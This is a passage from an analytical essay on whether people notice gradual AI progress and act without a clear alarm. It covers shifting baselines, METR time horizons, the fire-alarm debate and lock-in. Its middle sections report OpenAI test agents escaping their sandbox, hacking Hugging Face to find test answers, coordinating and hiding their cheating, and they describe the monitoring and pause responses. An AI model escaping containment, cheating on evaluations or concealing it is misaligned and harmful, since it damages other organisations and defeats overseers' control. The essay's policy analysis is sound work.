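Showing people the full record would correct for moving baselines, but experiments published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 suggest that the way the record is presented also matters. The researchers showed each participant how winters in a fictional town had changed over the years. One group saw a chart of average winter temperature, which rose gradually with the usual ups and downs. The other saw whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account, reports that they generated both datasets to have the same correlation with time.

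Compared with the temperature group, people who saw the lake data thought climate change had affected the town more. They even thought the temperature had changed more, although they had seen no temperatures. The difference was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54) in experiments with 799 people, so the average person in the lake group gave a higher rating than about two-thirds of the temperature group. The result also held with records from real lakes. PreventionWeb's *How clear and simple data visualizations bring climate crisis home*, an article by one of the researchers, counts over 2,000 participants, presumably because it includes more of the follow-up work.

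The researchers attribute this to yes-or-no data, which create the illusion of a sudden break. A lake that used to freeze most winters and now rarely does seems to have changed suddenly at some point, even if its chance of freezing fell a little every year.

Both groups could see the early years, so neither was relying on a rolling baseline. The study therefore supports a separate reason to think that smooth change is easy to underrate. It does not show which group was closer to the truth, and the sudden break that people perceived was an illusion. The temperature group noticed the trend but thought it mattered less.

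### Gradual misconduct

For years, the best-known experiments on noticing gradual change in other people's behaviour were those in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009). They are closer to the AI case than weather is, because the participants acted as watchdogs. In the basic design, participants approved or rejected someone else's estimates of the money in jars of coins. Approving a high estimate paid more, but carried a small risk of a penalty if a check found the estimate unreasonable. For some participants, the estimates jumped from around $10 to around $14. For others, they rose to the same level in steps of about 40 cents. Across four studies, the paper reported that watchdogs accepted inflated estimates more readily when the inflation was gradual, partly because they failed to notice it.

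That would strongly support the third premise if it were true, but one of the paper's two authors no longer believes it. Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators record the sources of the data in their joint papers, lists Gino as involved in collecting the data for all four studies and Max Bazerman as never having had the raw data for any of them. In February 2025 Bazerman wrote there that a direct replication of a representative study had not confirmed the result, and that he had lost faith in the paper's claims. A single failed replication cannot prove that gradual misconduct is always noticed, but the original paper no longer gives us reason to think that it goes unnoticed.

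Research on related questions does little to fill this gap. *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things*, a study of misreporting by company executives, found that auditors did not react to whether the misreporting had grown in small steps. Other experiments study people who commit misconduct, not those who are supposed to spot it. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) argues that small transgressions make larger ones more likely because people find excuses as they go along. In the four experiments in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, however, participants were more likely to commit severe corruption when the chance came all at once than when they had worked up to it through minor offences.

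The psychological evidence is uneven. The weather study makes it likely that casual observers adjust to gradual change within a few years, and the lake experiments found a moderate effect of presentation. None of this is sound experimental evidence that people whose job is to watch for a problem miss it because it grows slowly. That is a serious gap in the argument for AI, where companies and outside groups employ people to watch.

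### The moving bar for intelligence

People have often moved the standard by which they judge machines, a habit AI researchers call the AI effect. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter popularised a remark by the computer scientist Larry Tesler that AI is whatever has not been done yet. Chess is the usual example. Many people once thought playing it well required real intelligence, but after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it became common to say that chess had only ever needed fast calculation.

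The same arithmetic applies when a bar moves ahead of events instead of trailing behind them like the baseline in the weather study. If the bar for "real" intelligence rises as fast as machines improve, the gap stays constant, and every new system looks like a modest advance that falls short of what would matter.

Events in the autumn of 2026 show how hard it is to tell when a standard has changed. On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that the company said the model probably marked the onset of AGI, which its charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle test meant to require learning on the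 spot. Those scores leave little room to measure further progress on either test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from the actual work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the group's standard for an employee.

OpenAI's definition was always about work, and puzzle scores were only a stand-in for that, so someone who holds to the definition can fairly object to the company's announcement. Hong's result therefore need not be one more case of people raising the standard after a machine had met it. Standards of intelligence sometimes change because people learn from a machine's success that the test measured less than they had thought, and they are right to look for a better one.

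If critics say beforehand what would change their minds, others can later tell whether their standards have changed. A critic who wrote down in 2020 that an AI worker must handle a vague assignment from start to finish, and who still says so in 2026, has kept the same standard. One who demanded good chess, then good conversation, then hard mathematics, and dismissed each in turn, has probably changed standards. But few people write their standards down. And a definition that rests on "most" valuable work has no exact threshold, so even honest people who agree on it can disagree for years about whether AI has met it.

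The lake experiments suggest that recording yes-or-no facts and when they changed could be a partial remedy. For example, a list could record whether an AI system has finished a software task that takes a person a week, and when one first did. The answer stays on the list after people have got used to it, even if they come to think it matters less than they expected.

### A trend that people measure closely

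One objection is that although people's impressions of the weather may drift, researchers test each new AI system and plot the results. Anyone with the full plot has a fixed baseline.

The most influential of these plots comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR collects well-defined tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of them, recording how long they take. An AI system then attempts each task, usually six times. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the system's chance of success based on how long a task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that estimated chance is one half.

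A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works. The AI often finishes several times faster than a person would. It also won't necessarily succeed half the time on every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

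The series begins with models from 2019, and the horizon has grown roughly exponentially since then. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with a larger set of tasks, estimates the doubling time at 196 days over the whole series and 131 days since 2023. The newest figures are in a November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

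At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year. That growth would be noticeable even against a rolling baseline, since someone who compared each year's models only with the previous year's would still see a tenfold gap.

The time horizon measurements contain a good deal of error, but hardly enough to hide the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, though one kind of systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A pessimistic assumption is that a new measurement arrives each month with noise as large as that factor. Even then, by the formula of Weatherhead and colleagues, the trend is so fast that it would show up in a little over a year, but the horizon would have grown about thirteenfold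 by that time.

The objection holds for the kind of ability that METR measures. People who follow AI have had no excuse for missing the trend since the plot became famous, though whether they act on it depends on politics and on what they expect of one another. The objection is weaker in four respects.

One limitation is coverage. METR's original tasks are cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. The November update added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long record would be most valuable for these abilities, but METR has only just begun to build one.

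Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the point more harshly. He compares projections from METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At a success rate of 80%, the projected task length is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October 2026. Internal work is messier than METR's tasks, so both sets of numbers could be correct. Even so, a government that followed the projections would believe it had far less time than one that followed the companies' figures.

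Another weakness is that models keep reaching the limit of what the tasks can measure. The tasks behind the original plot mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and even the larger set had few tasks the newest models could not do. In May, METR added a warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The new tasks in the November update extend the range, and the update's full title states that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

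Every change of instrument can make new measurements hard to compare with old ones, a problem ozone scientists also have when they replace a sensor. METR handles this sensibly by recalculating results for older models, but the effect of a change can still be large. When METR switched to a bigger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, so past progress had been considerably faster than the old tasks suggested.

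The straight line on METR's chart can also make progress look more even than it was. Each doubling of human time takes up the same space on the chart, but equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If so, the line understates how much harder the recent gains were.

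The last weakness is that a long fixed baseline can mislead when the speed of progress changes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes predicting in January 2026 what the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. The average rate since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up and raised the guess to 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, the new model Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and by the autumn the best models had reached roughly a working week, close to the top of Cotra's range.

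Cotra was watching the trend more closely than almost anyone and remembered where it began, but gave the older, slower years too much weight. A fixed baseline is useful for measuring how far AI has come, but judging how fast it is moving requires comparing the recent rate with an earlier one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* makes this comparison and finds a clear speed-up in several measures at about the time the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in 2024. The group warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

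### Choosing what to compare with

Setting a baseline means deciding what counts as "before", which can be hard. International climate agreements set limits on warming relative to "pre-industrial" temperatures, but Hawkins, Ortega and colleagues argue in *Estimating Changes in Global Temperature Since the Preindustrial Period* that negotiators should define the term better or avoid it, because otherwise people cannot tell how close the world is to those limits.

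Anthropic faced the same choice in writing its safety policy, which includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets this threshold when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI's contribution is a plausible cause. This fixed baseline is a good choice. If progress sped up by 6% a month, its pace would double in a year, but a company that compared each month only with the one before would never see an increase of more than 6%.

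By November 2026 Anthropic was close to this threshold or past it. It told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thought it already had. The main outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own work on AI research probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

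The uncertainty range for that estimate runs from about 1.3 to 3 times, so the same evidence fits a company well short of its threshold and one far beyond it. METR also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. People outside the company can therefore see the baseline and the estimate, but they can't check most of the evidence behind the estimate.

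## Whether people act without an alarm

People who notice a dangerous trend may still do nothing because each is waiting to see whether anyone else is worried. Suppose five officials privately think a new AI system is dangerous, and each would support a delay if at least two of the others did. All five would support a delay if they knew each other's views, but they don't, so nobody proposes one. A quick show of hands would settle the matter, even though it would teach them nothing new about the AI system.

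The show of hands would create *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Without common knowledge, a group can fall into *pluralistic ignorance*, in which people hide their own doubts and infer from others' calm that nobody else has any.

### The smoke-filled room

The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published the best-known experiment on this in 1968. According to an online textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico, participants filled in a questionnaire in a small room while the researchers released white smoke through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror. The smoke thickened until it filled the room.

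Of the participants who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When the other two people in the room were actors told to stay calm, only 10% did. Latané and Darley also ran eight groups of three genuine participants. In five of those groups, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. If each member of a group had been as likely to report the smoke as someone alone, and had acted independently, somebody would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Instead, somebody reported it in three of the eight groups, or 38%. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is very large.

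The reason they sat there is less clear. Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, quotes the original paper on what the participants said afterwards. Those who had stayed said they had decided there was no fire. Many thought the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room.

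The people who didn't report the smoke may have been afraid of looking silly and unwilling to admit it, even to themselves. Or they may have misread the smoke because the others seemed calm, which is closer to what Latané and Darley believed. People who are held back by embarrassment need permission to act, but those who have misjudged the situation need better evidence.

Groups are not always so passive. In *Would I be helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) studied security-camera footage of public conflicts and found that bystanders usually step in. The footage covered 219 arguments and assaults in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town, and the chance that at least one person would help rose with the number of bystanders, according to Lancaster University's *Bystanders will intervene to help victims of aggressive public disputes*. The opposite happened with the smoke, perhaps because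 a fight is hard to mistake for anything else.

Advanced AI is more like the smoke, because the signs can be interpreted in several ways. But while one person can report smoke or pull two men apart, changing course on AI requires many people to act together. Plenty of people have already reported the danger they see in AI, but many others would have to believe them and join in acting on it.

### Yudkowsky's argument

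Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, applied the smoke experiment to AI in a 2017 essay. His argument has five steps.

1. People in groups often fail to act on ambiguous signs of danger because they fear looking foolish, and they mistake this fear for doubt about the evidence.
2. A fire alarm gets them moving by making it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable.
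3. The signs that AGI is near will stay ambiguous until very late.
4. So no development short of AGI itself will work as an alarm.
5. People who are waiting for one will therefore wait until it is too late to do much.

To support the second step, Yudkowsky points out that most fire alarms are false. An alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, yet people who would sit and watch the smoke will get up for the alarm. He concludes that the alarm's main effect is social.

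Yudkowsky supports the third step with examples of people who misjudged a breakthrough even though they were much closer to it than the public was. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and the two of them flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky also asked a panel of eminent AI researchers, who had been agreeing that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

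This step has held up well. After OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra probably marked the onset of AGI, people still argued about whether AGI had arrived and did not agree on what to do.

Yudkowsky's claim is about signs of capability, not warning shots. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an explainer on the term, distinguishes the two by saying that fire alarms typically involve no damage or misbehaviour by an AI. Warning shots could therefore be common even if Yudkowsky is right that there will be no fire alarm. But he also expected nasty surprises to do little good, because he thought institutions that had ignored a foreseeable danger were not competent enough to respond well when part of it arrived.

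### Grace's reply

Grace agrees that being around others makes people less cautious, but she disputes the second step and much of what Yudkowsky concludes from it. Real fire alarms often fail to make people leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment that added a ringing alarm, participants surrounded by calm actors still stayed put. Grace also recounts a 1979 fire in a Woolworths store in Manchester that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals. She thinks that when alarms do work, it is often because they wake people up or because someone in authority has decided in advance that everyone must leave.

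Grace doubts that people need a single moment that gives them permission to act. If a room smells of smoke, someone asks whether anyone else has noticed, a second person says maybe, and a third goes to look. Each expression of concern makes the next one less embarrassing. She calls this "the normal dance of accumulating evidence and escalating discussion" and thinks societies treat most dangers the same way.

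This process can work without an alarm, but small differences can stop it. In a smoky room of ten people, one might leave unprompted, another after seeing one person go, another after seeing two, and so on up to nine. Each departure then prompts the next until the room is empty. But if the second person needs to see two people leave instead of one, the first person goes and the other nine stay. The two groups are almost equally worried, so nobody could tell from a survey of their opinions which one would empty the room.

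Grace lists several dangers that people took seriously without any alarm she knows of. Recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms, is the best example. Some early experiments worried a few scientists, and despite opposition from colleagues, the discussion led to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where researchers agreed on safety rules before the technique had hurt anyone. It helped that the worried scientists could restrict their own work, and that little money depended on it yet.

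The response to ozone depletion partly supports her view. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the evidence strongly supported the theory that chlorofluorocarbons were depleting ozone, and several national bans followed. But countries didn't agree on a global treaty until 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, a discovery that was much more like an alarm.

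Grace's other cases are weaker evidence that people act without an alarm. Concern about climate change has grown for decades without one decisive event, but emissions have grown too. Covid was already killing people when most governments acted, so their response is not evidence that people act before the harm begins. The bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 was one of the clearest alarms in history, though Grace observes that it is hard to say what the equivalent of leaving a burning building would have been.

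There is good evidence that people can become worried gradually, but less evidence that they act in time. Grace acknowledges in a footnote that she suspects people will act together on AI too late.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the open internet. The models got out, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and looked there for answers to the test. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack to July 9–13.

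Hugging Face, the victim, raised the alarm when it disclosed the attack on July 16, after the attack was over. Forlini, citing Reuters, writes that OpenAI's staff began to see signs that their own models had escaped only on the weekend of July 18–19, and that the company admitted this publicly on July 21. A week later, OpenAI added that the models had broken into four accounts on four services.

Even then, people learned the size of the incident in stages. In late July, the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) described two agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) and more than 17,600 actions. In August, METR published an independent review. Its main finding, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, was that about 700 agents had taken part over six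 days.

METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents for the test (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. He said the agents found ways to cheat and then spent days trying to hide it.

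Most of the agents' actions failed, but enough worked to open a route. As with the ten-step task in the first section, steady gains on each step can bring sudden success on the whole task. Gradual progress in capability can therefore still produce alarming events, which weakens the case against gradual paths.

### Two pauses

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let work resume gradually.

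On August 18, OpenAI announced further measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also extended its monitoring, which had not previously covered every run in which models used tools. Under the new procedure, according to Fortune (2026), an alert should reach staff within 30 minutes, and they must pause the run unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

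Of these steps, the monitoring alone adds about 20% to OpenAI's computing costs for whatever it covers. But for the industry as a whole, the steps were an adjustment rather than a change of course. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* stresses how specific the pause was, and reports that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only sixteen days after the announcement.

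The second pause ran from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training has since resumed without live internet access.

### Congress and the calls to slow down

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems. The two representatives cited the incident as an example, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. They had probably started work on the bill before the admission, since two days is a short time to write one, and used the incident as an occasion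 to introduce it.

The Senate took longer to respond. On September 10 the Republican Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and the Democrat Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill that week to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a regulator set safety rules. Congress usually does little, according to the same report. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and its safeguards over three years, and Congress barely followed up.

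At the hearing on September 30, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said of the recent incidents, "These are our warning shots." By then, senators from both parties were saying publicly, in front of one another, that they were worried. Common knowledge forms through such statements, and years of published trend lines had achieved less in Congress.

It did not give them a common plan. Gary Peters, a Democrat, worried that slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not slow down too, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Grace had foreseen that people who agree something is wrong can still disagree about how to respond, such as whether to take a look or jump out of the window.

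An alarm can't resolve the part of that disagreement that is about interests. If China would race ahead whatever the United States did, more frightening evidence would not make it any safer for one side to pause alone. But if Gallego is right, the two governments might be in a situation like the smoke-filled room, each taking the other's haste as a sign that it isn't afraid.

An alarm can also send people in the wrong direction. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 alarmed Americans about a danger that had been building for years, and within a year Congress had passed a large education act to help the country catch up. A senator who fears China more than rogue agents could similarly conclude from Hugging Face that the country should speed up.

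### What else was changing

It is hard to say how much of this the incident caused, because OpenAI gave three reasons for its August measures: the incident, early evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in its safety policy, and rapid progress in its internal research. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra might be at that level and immediately required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. That conclusion alone might well have led to some slowdown.

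The causes of action in Congress are also hard to separate. Two days before the Senate inquiries began, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation because he believed the leading companies cared more about beating one another than about safety. In ABC News's view, lawmakers were responding partly to him. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reports that Hawley used recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has also proposed a plan for pacing development.

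One way to separate the causes is to look at the content of each response. The Kill Switch Act cited the attack, and OpenAI's stricter isolation of its research systems addresses the failure that let the agents out. OpenAI also backs a rule that developers must promptly tell any organisation whose security their models have breached. That rule probably would not have been a priority without the attack on Hugging Face.

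Other responses seem to owe more to the trend. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on September 9, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety rules and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He also endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to support, and attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. His main reasons for urgency were Astra's abilities, early signs that AI was speeding up AI research, and an essay by the company's chief scientist, and did not include the attack. OpenAI had an obvious motive to present its new position as foresight rather than a reaction to an embarrassing failure, but the capability evidence was real and had grown a great deal since the spring.

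It most likely took both the incident and the trend to make people act. METR's plot had been famous for some time without prompting anything like OpenAI's pauses. If a group of much weaker agents had cheated on a test, people would probably have seen it as a curiosity. The attack gave people a specific event, with a date and a victim, that a senator could describe, and the trend gave them reason to think the next one would be worse.

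That partly supports both sides of the older argument. Grace was right that evidence, events and people willing to speak up can build on one another without a universal alarm, and Yudkowsky was right that people could still dispute even a dramatic sign. For example, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account stressed that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which people who want reassurance can take as a reason not to worry.

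### Forecasts of a response to a warning shot

In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just called for a six-month pause in AI development, asked forecasters and AI experts how much difference a warning shot would make. The median forecast was a 10% chance that the United States would restrict the computing power used in training runs by 2025, rising to 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first. Participants reasoned that such an event could win support for policies that were then outside the political mainstream.

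The workshop had about 20 participants, and on average only five or six answered each question. The United States did not adopt such limits by 2025, but that is unsurprising under either forecast.

The definition of the catastrophe also inflates the gap between 10% and 30%. A disaster, or several within 30 days, counted only if it led at least one head of state, cabinet member or similar official from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express public concern. That condition already includes a political reaction, and governments that are ready to voice alarm are more likely to regulate for other reasons too, so the disaster cannot explain the whole gap. Senators are not on the list, so the congressional response to Hugging Face would not by itself have made it count.

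Even taken at face value, the forecast was that a warning shot would triple the chance of limits, but only to 30%. The same group expected warning shots to be common, putting the chance of a moderate catastrophe by 2030 at 80%, but expected few of them to bring a strong response.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that governments should not wait for an alarm. In *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that the world can act on ordinary warnings now, and that most of the remaining hope will be gone if governments hold out for unambiguous evidence and perfect consensus.

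### When incidents become routine

Frequent warning shots could also wear people out. Grace had to flee an Oxford dormitory so many times in quick succession that by the last alarm she was fairly unconcerned about fire. AI incidents may be heading the same way. On July 22, Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026) remarked that first-of-their-kind security incidents seemed to be arriving rapidly. By August, Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* had a list of related stories. One covered 19 instances in which British government testers found models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempting attacks. Another covered Anthropic's statement that Claude had hacked three companies, under a headline that asked whether this was a "real worry or marketing".

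If people compare each incident only with the last few, they can miss a steady rise in harm. They will also have seen many incidents pass without catastrophe, so they may reasonably conclude that most incidents are survivable. But their evidence will come from weaker systems than the ones they are about to face.

Incidents also cannot serve as warnings if nobody hears about them, and many may never become public. Senator Andy Kim raised this concern at the September hearing. OpenAI itself learned of the July attack only after Hugging Face disclosed it.

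So far, OpenAI's behaviour is evidence against the worry. The company stopped more of its work after a model had limited access to the internet in September than after an attack by 700 agents, which was a much more serious event. In the same month, it shelved a planned model that had fallen short in alignment tests. But two incidents within three months are too few to show a pattern, and OpenAI was under investigation at the time. It also had staff whose job was to respond to alerts and a procedure for deciding when to stop. Voters and legislators have neither, so they could lose interest long before the company does.

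## Why changing course becomes harder with time

Even when people see a danger and agree about it, the change they want may be much harder to make than it would have been a few years earlier. This is the fourth premise of the case against gradual paths, and scholars of technology debated it long before anyone applied it to AI.

### Too early to know, too late to change

The technology policy scholar David Collingridge described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is the car. An early British royal commission thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time the larger effects were clear, people had built suburbs that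 were hard to live in without a car.

In the inequality from the first section, *R* + *L* < *T*, ignorance makes the recognition time *R* long, and entrenchment increases the lead time *L* while people wait.

Neither half of the Collingridge dilemma always holds. Countries sometimes get rid of an entrenched technology, as they did with the chlorofluorocarbons that damaged the ozone layer. And "ignorance" is an odd word for the early problem with advanced AI, because researchers have warned for decades that people could lose control of it. The difficulty has been convincing others.

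Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they could correct, where mistakes would be quick to discover and easy to undo, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. In later work he called this "intelligent trial and error". Many people would make decisions separately, designs would stay flexible, and innovation would come in increments small enough for people to learn from each.

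Collingridge favoured small steps, but he also wanted each step to leave the next decision open, and a step's size is a poor guide to whether it does. Suppose two companies make equally small improvements to their AI models. One offers its new model through its own servers, and the other publishes its new model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). If something goes wrong, the first company can withdraw its model in an afternoon, but the second can't, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them.

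### How a small lead becomes permanent

In the 1980s the economist Brian Arthur showed how a technology can become entrenched without anyone deciding that it should. In his model, two technologies compete for two kinds of buyer, who arrive one at a time in random order. Each kind naturally prefers one of the technologies, but both also gain from choosing what earlier buyers chose. For example, a popular machine has more repair shops and more people who know how to use it.

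In *Competing Technologies*, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2010) ran the model with specific numbers. One kind of buyer gets 0.8 units of value from A itself and 0.2 from B, and the other kind gets the reverse. Each earlier buyer of a technology adds 0.01 to its value. The table shows how someone who naturally prefers B would choose.

| Earlier buyers of A | Earlier buyers of B | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
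|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1.20 | 1.80 | B |
| 130 | 100 | 1.50 | 1.80 | B |
| 160 | 100 | 1.80 | 1.80 | Either |
| 161 | 100 | 1.81 | 1.80 | A |

Only the lead matters. Once A is more than 60 buyers ahead (the difference in natural preference, 0.6, divided by 0.01), even people who prefer B choose A, so A gets every later sale and its lead keeps growing. This is called *lock-in*. B locks in the same way if it gets more than 60 buyers ahead. Because buyers arrive at random, one of the two eventually gets that far ahead.

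If both kinds of buyer are equally common, that takes about 3,700 sales on average. By then the leader has only about 51% of all sales so far, so someone following the market shares would see a near tie just as the contest ended.

The cost of reversing the outcome then rises with every sale. Suppose a government wanted to keep B on the market by subsidizing buyers who naturally prefer it. When A's lead is 61, a subsidy of just over 0.01 per buyer would be enough. A hundred sales later the subsidy would have to be about 1, and a thousand sales later about 10, although no single sale would raise it by more than 0.01.

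Because the order of arrival is a matter of luck, the better technology may not win. In Arthur's example of the video recorder, shops stocked fewer tapes for Betamax as more households bought machines for the rival format, VHS. The QWERTY keyboard is a more famous and more disputed case. *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories* (Dolfsma and Leydesdorff, 2009) describes it as a layout that was designed to keep typewriters from jamming and survived after the jamming problem had gone. Some economists deny that keeping it was a mistake.

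The model is about rival products, whereas the worry about AI is more often that it will displace human work. A similar process could happen there. For example, as more firms use AI for translation, fewer people might train as translators, making it harder for firms that prefer a human translator to hire one. But nobody has measured an equivalent of the 0.01 for tasks like this, so the model shows only that entrenchment through small steps is possible.

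### Avoiding lock-in and breaking it

Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar found that lock-in is less certain than Arthur's model suggests. When they simulated buyers who couldn't perceive a lead smaller than 5% of the market and followed their natural preference if they saw no clear leader, lock-in disappeared in nine out of ten simulations. The lead of 61 among 3,700 buyers calculated earlier is under 2%, too small for these buyers to notice. The result was similar when buyers gave up their preference only for a gain of at least 5%.

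This complicates the idea that overlooking small changes is dangerous. In this version of the model, inattention keeps both technologies in use, because a lead that nobody notices doesn't attract new users. Inattention would offer less protection where people feel the disadvantage directly. A company whose competitors have cut their costs with AI will notice its own losses, even if it doesn't know how many firms use AI.

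Once a market is locked in, a better rival helps little. In one set of simulations, the researchers waited until product A had two-thirds of a market of more than 2,000 buyers. They then made product B ten times as attractive in itself and A only a tenth as attractive, but A stayed locked in every time. The market tended to return to balance when people who preferred B no longer benefited from choosing what earlier buyers had chosen. Rules that let customers keep their phone number when they change company are a practical example, because they make it matter less which company a person joined first.

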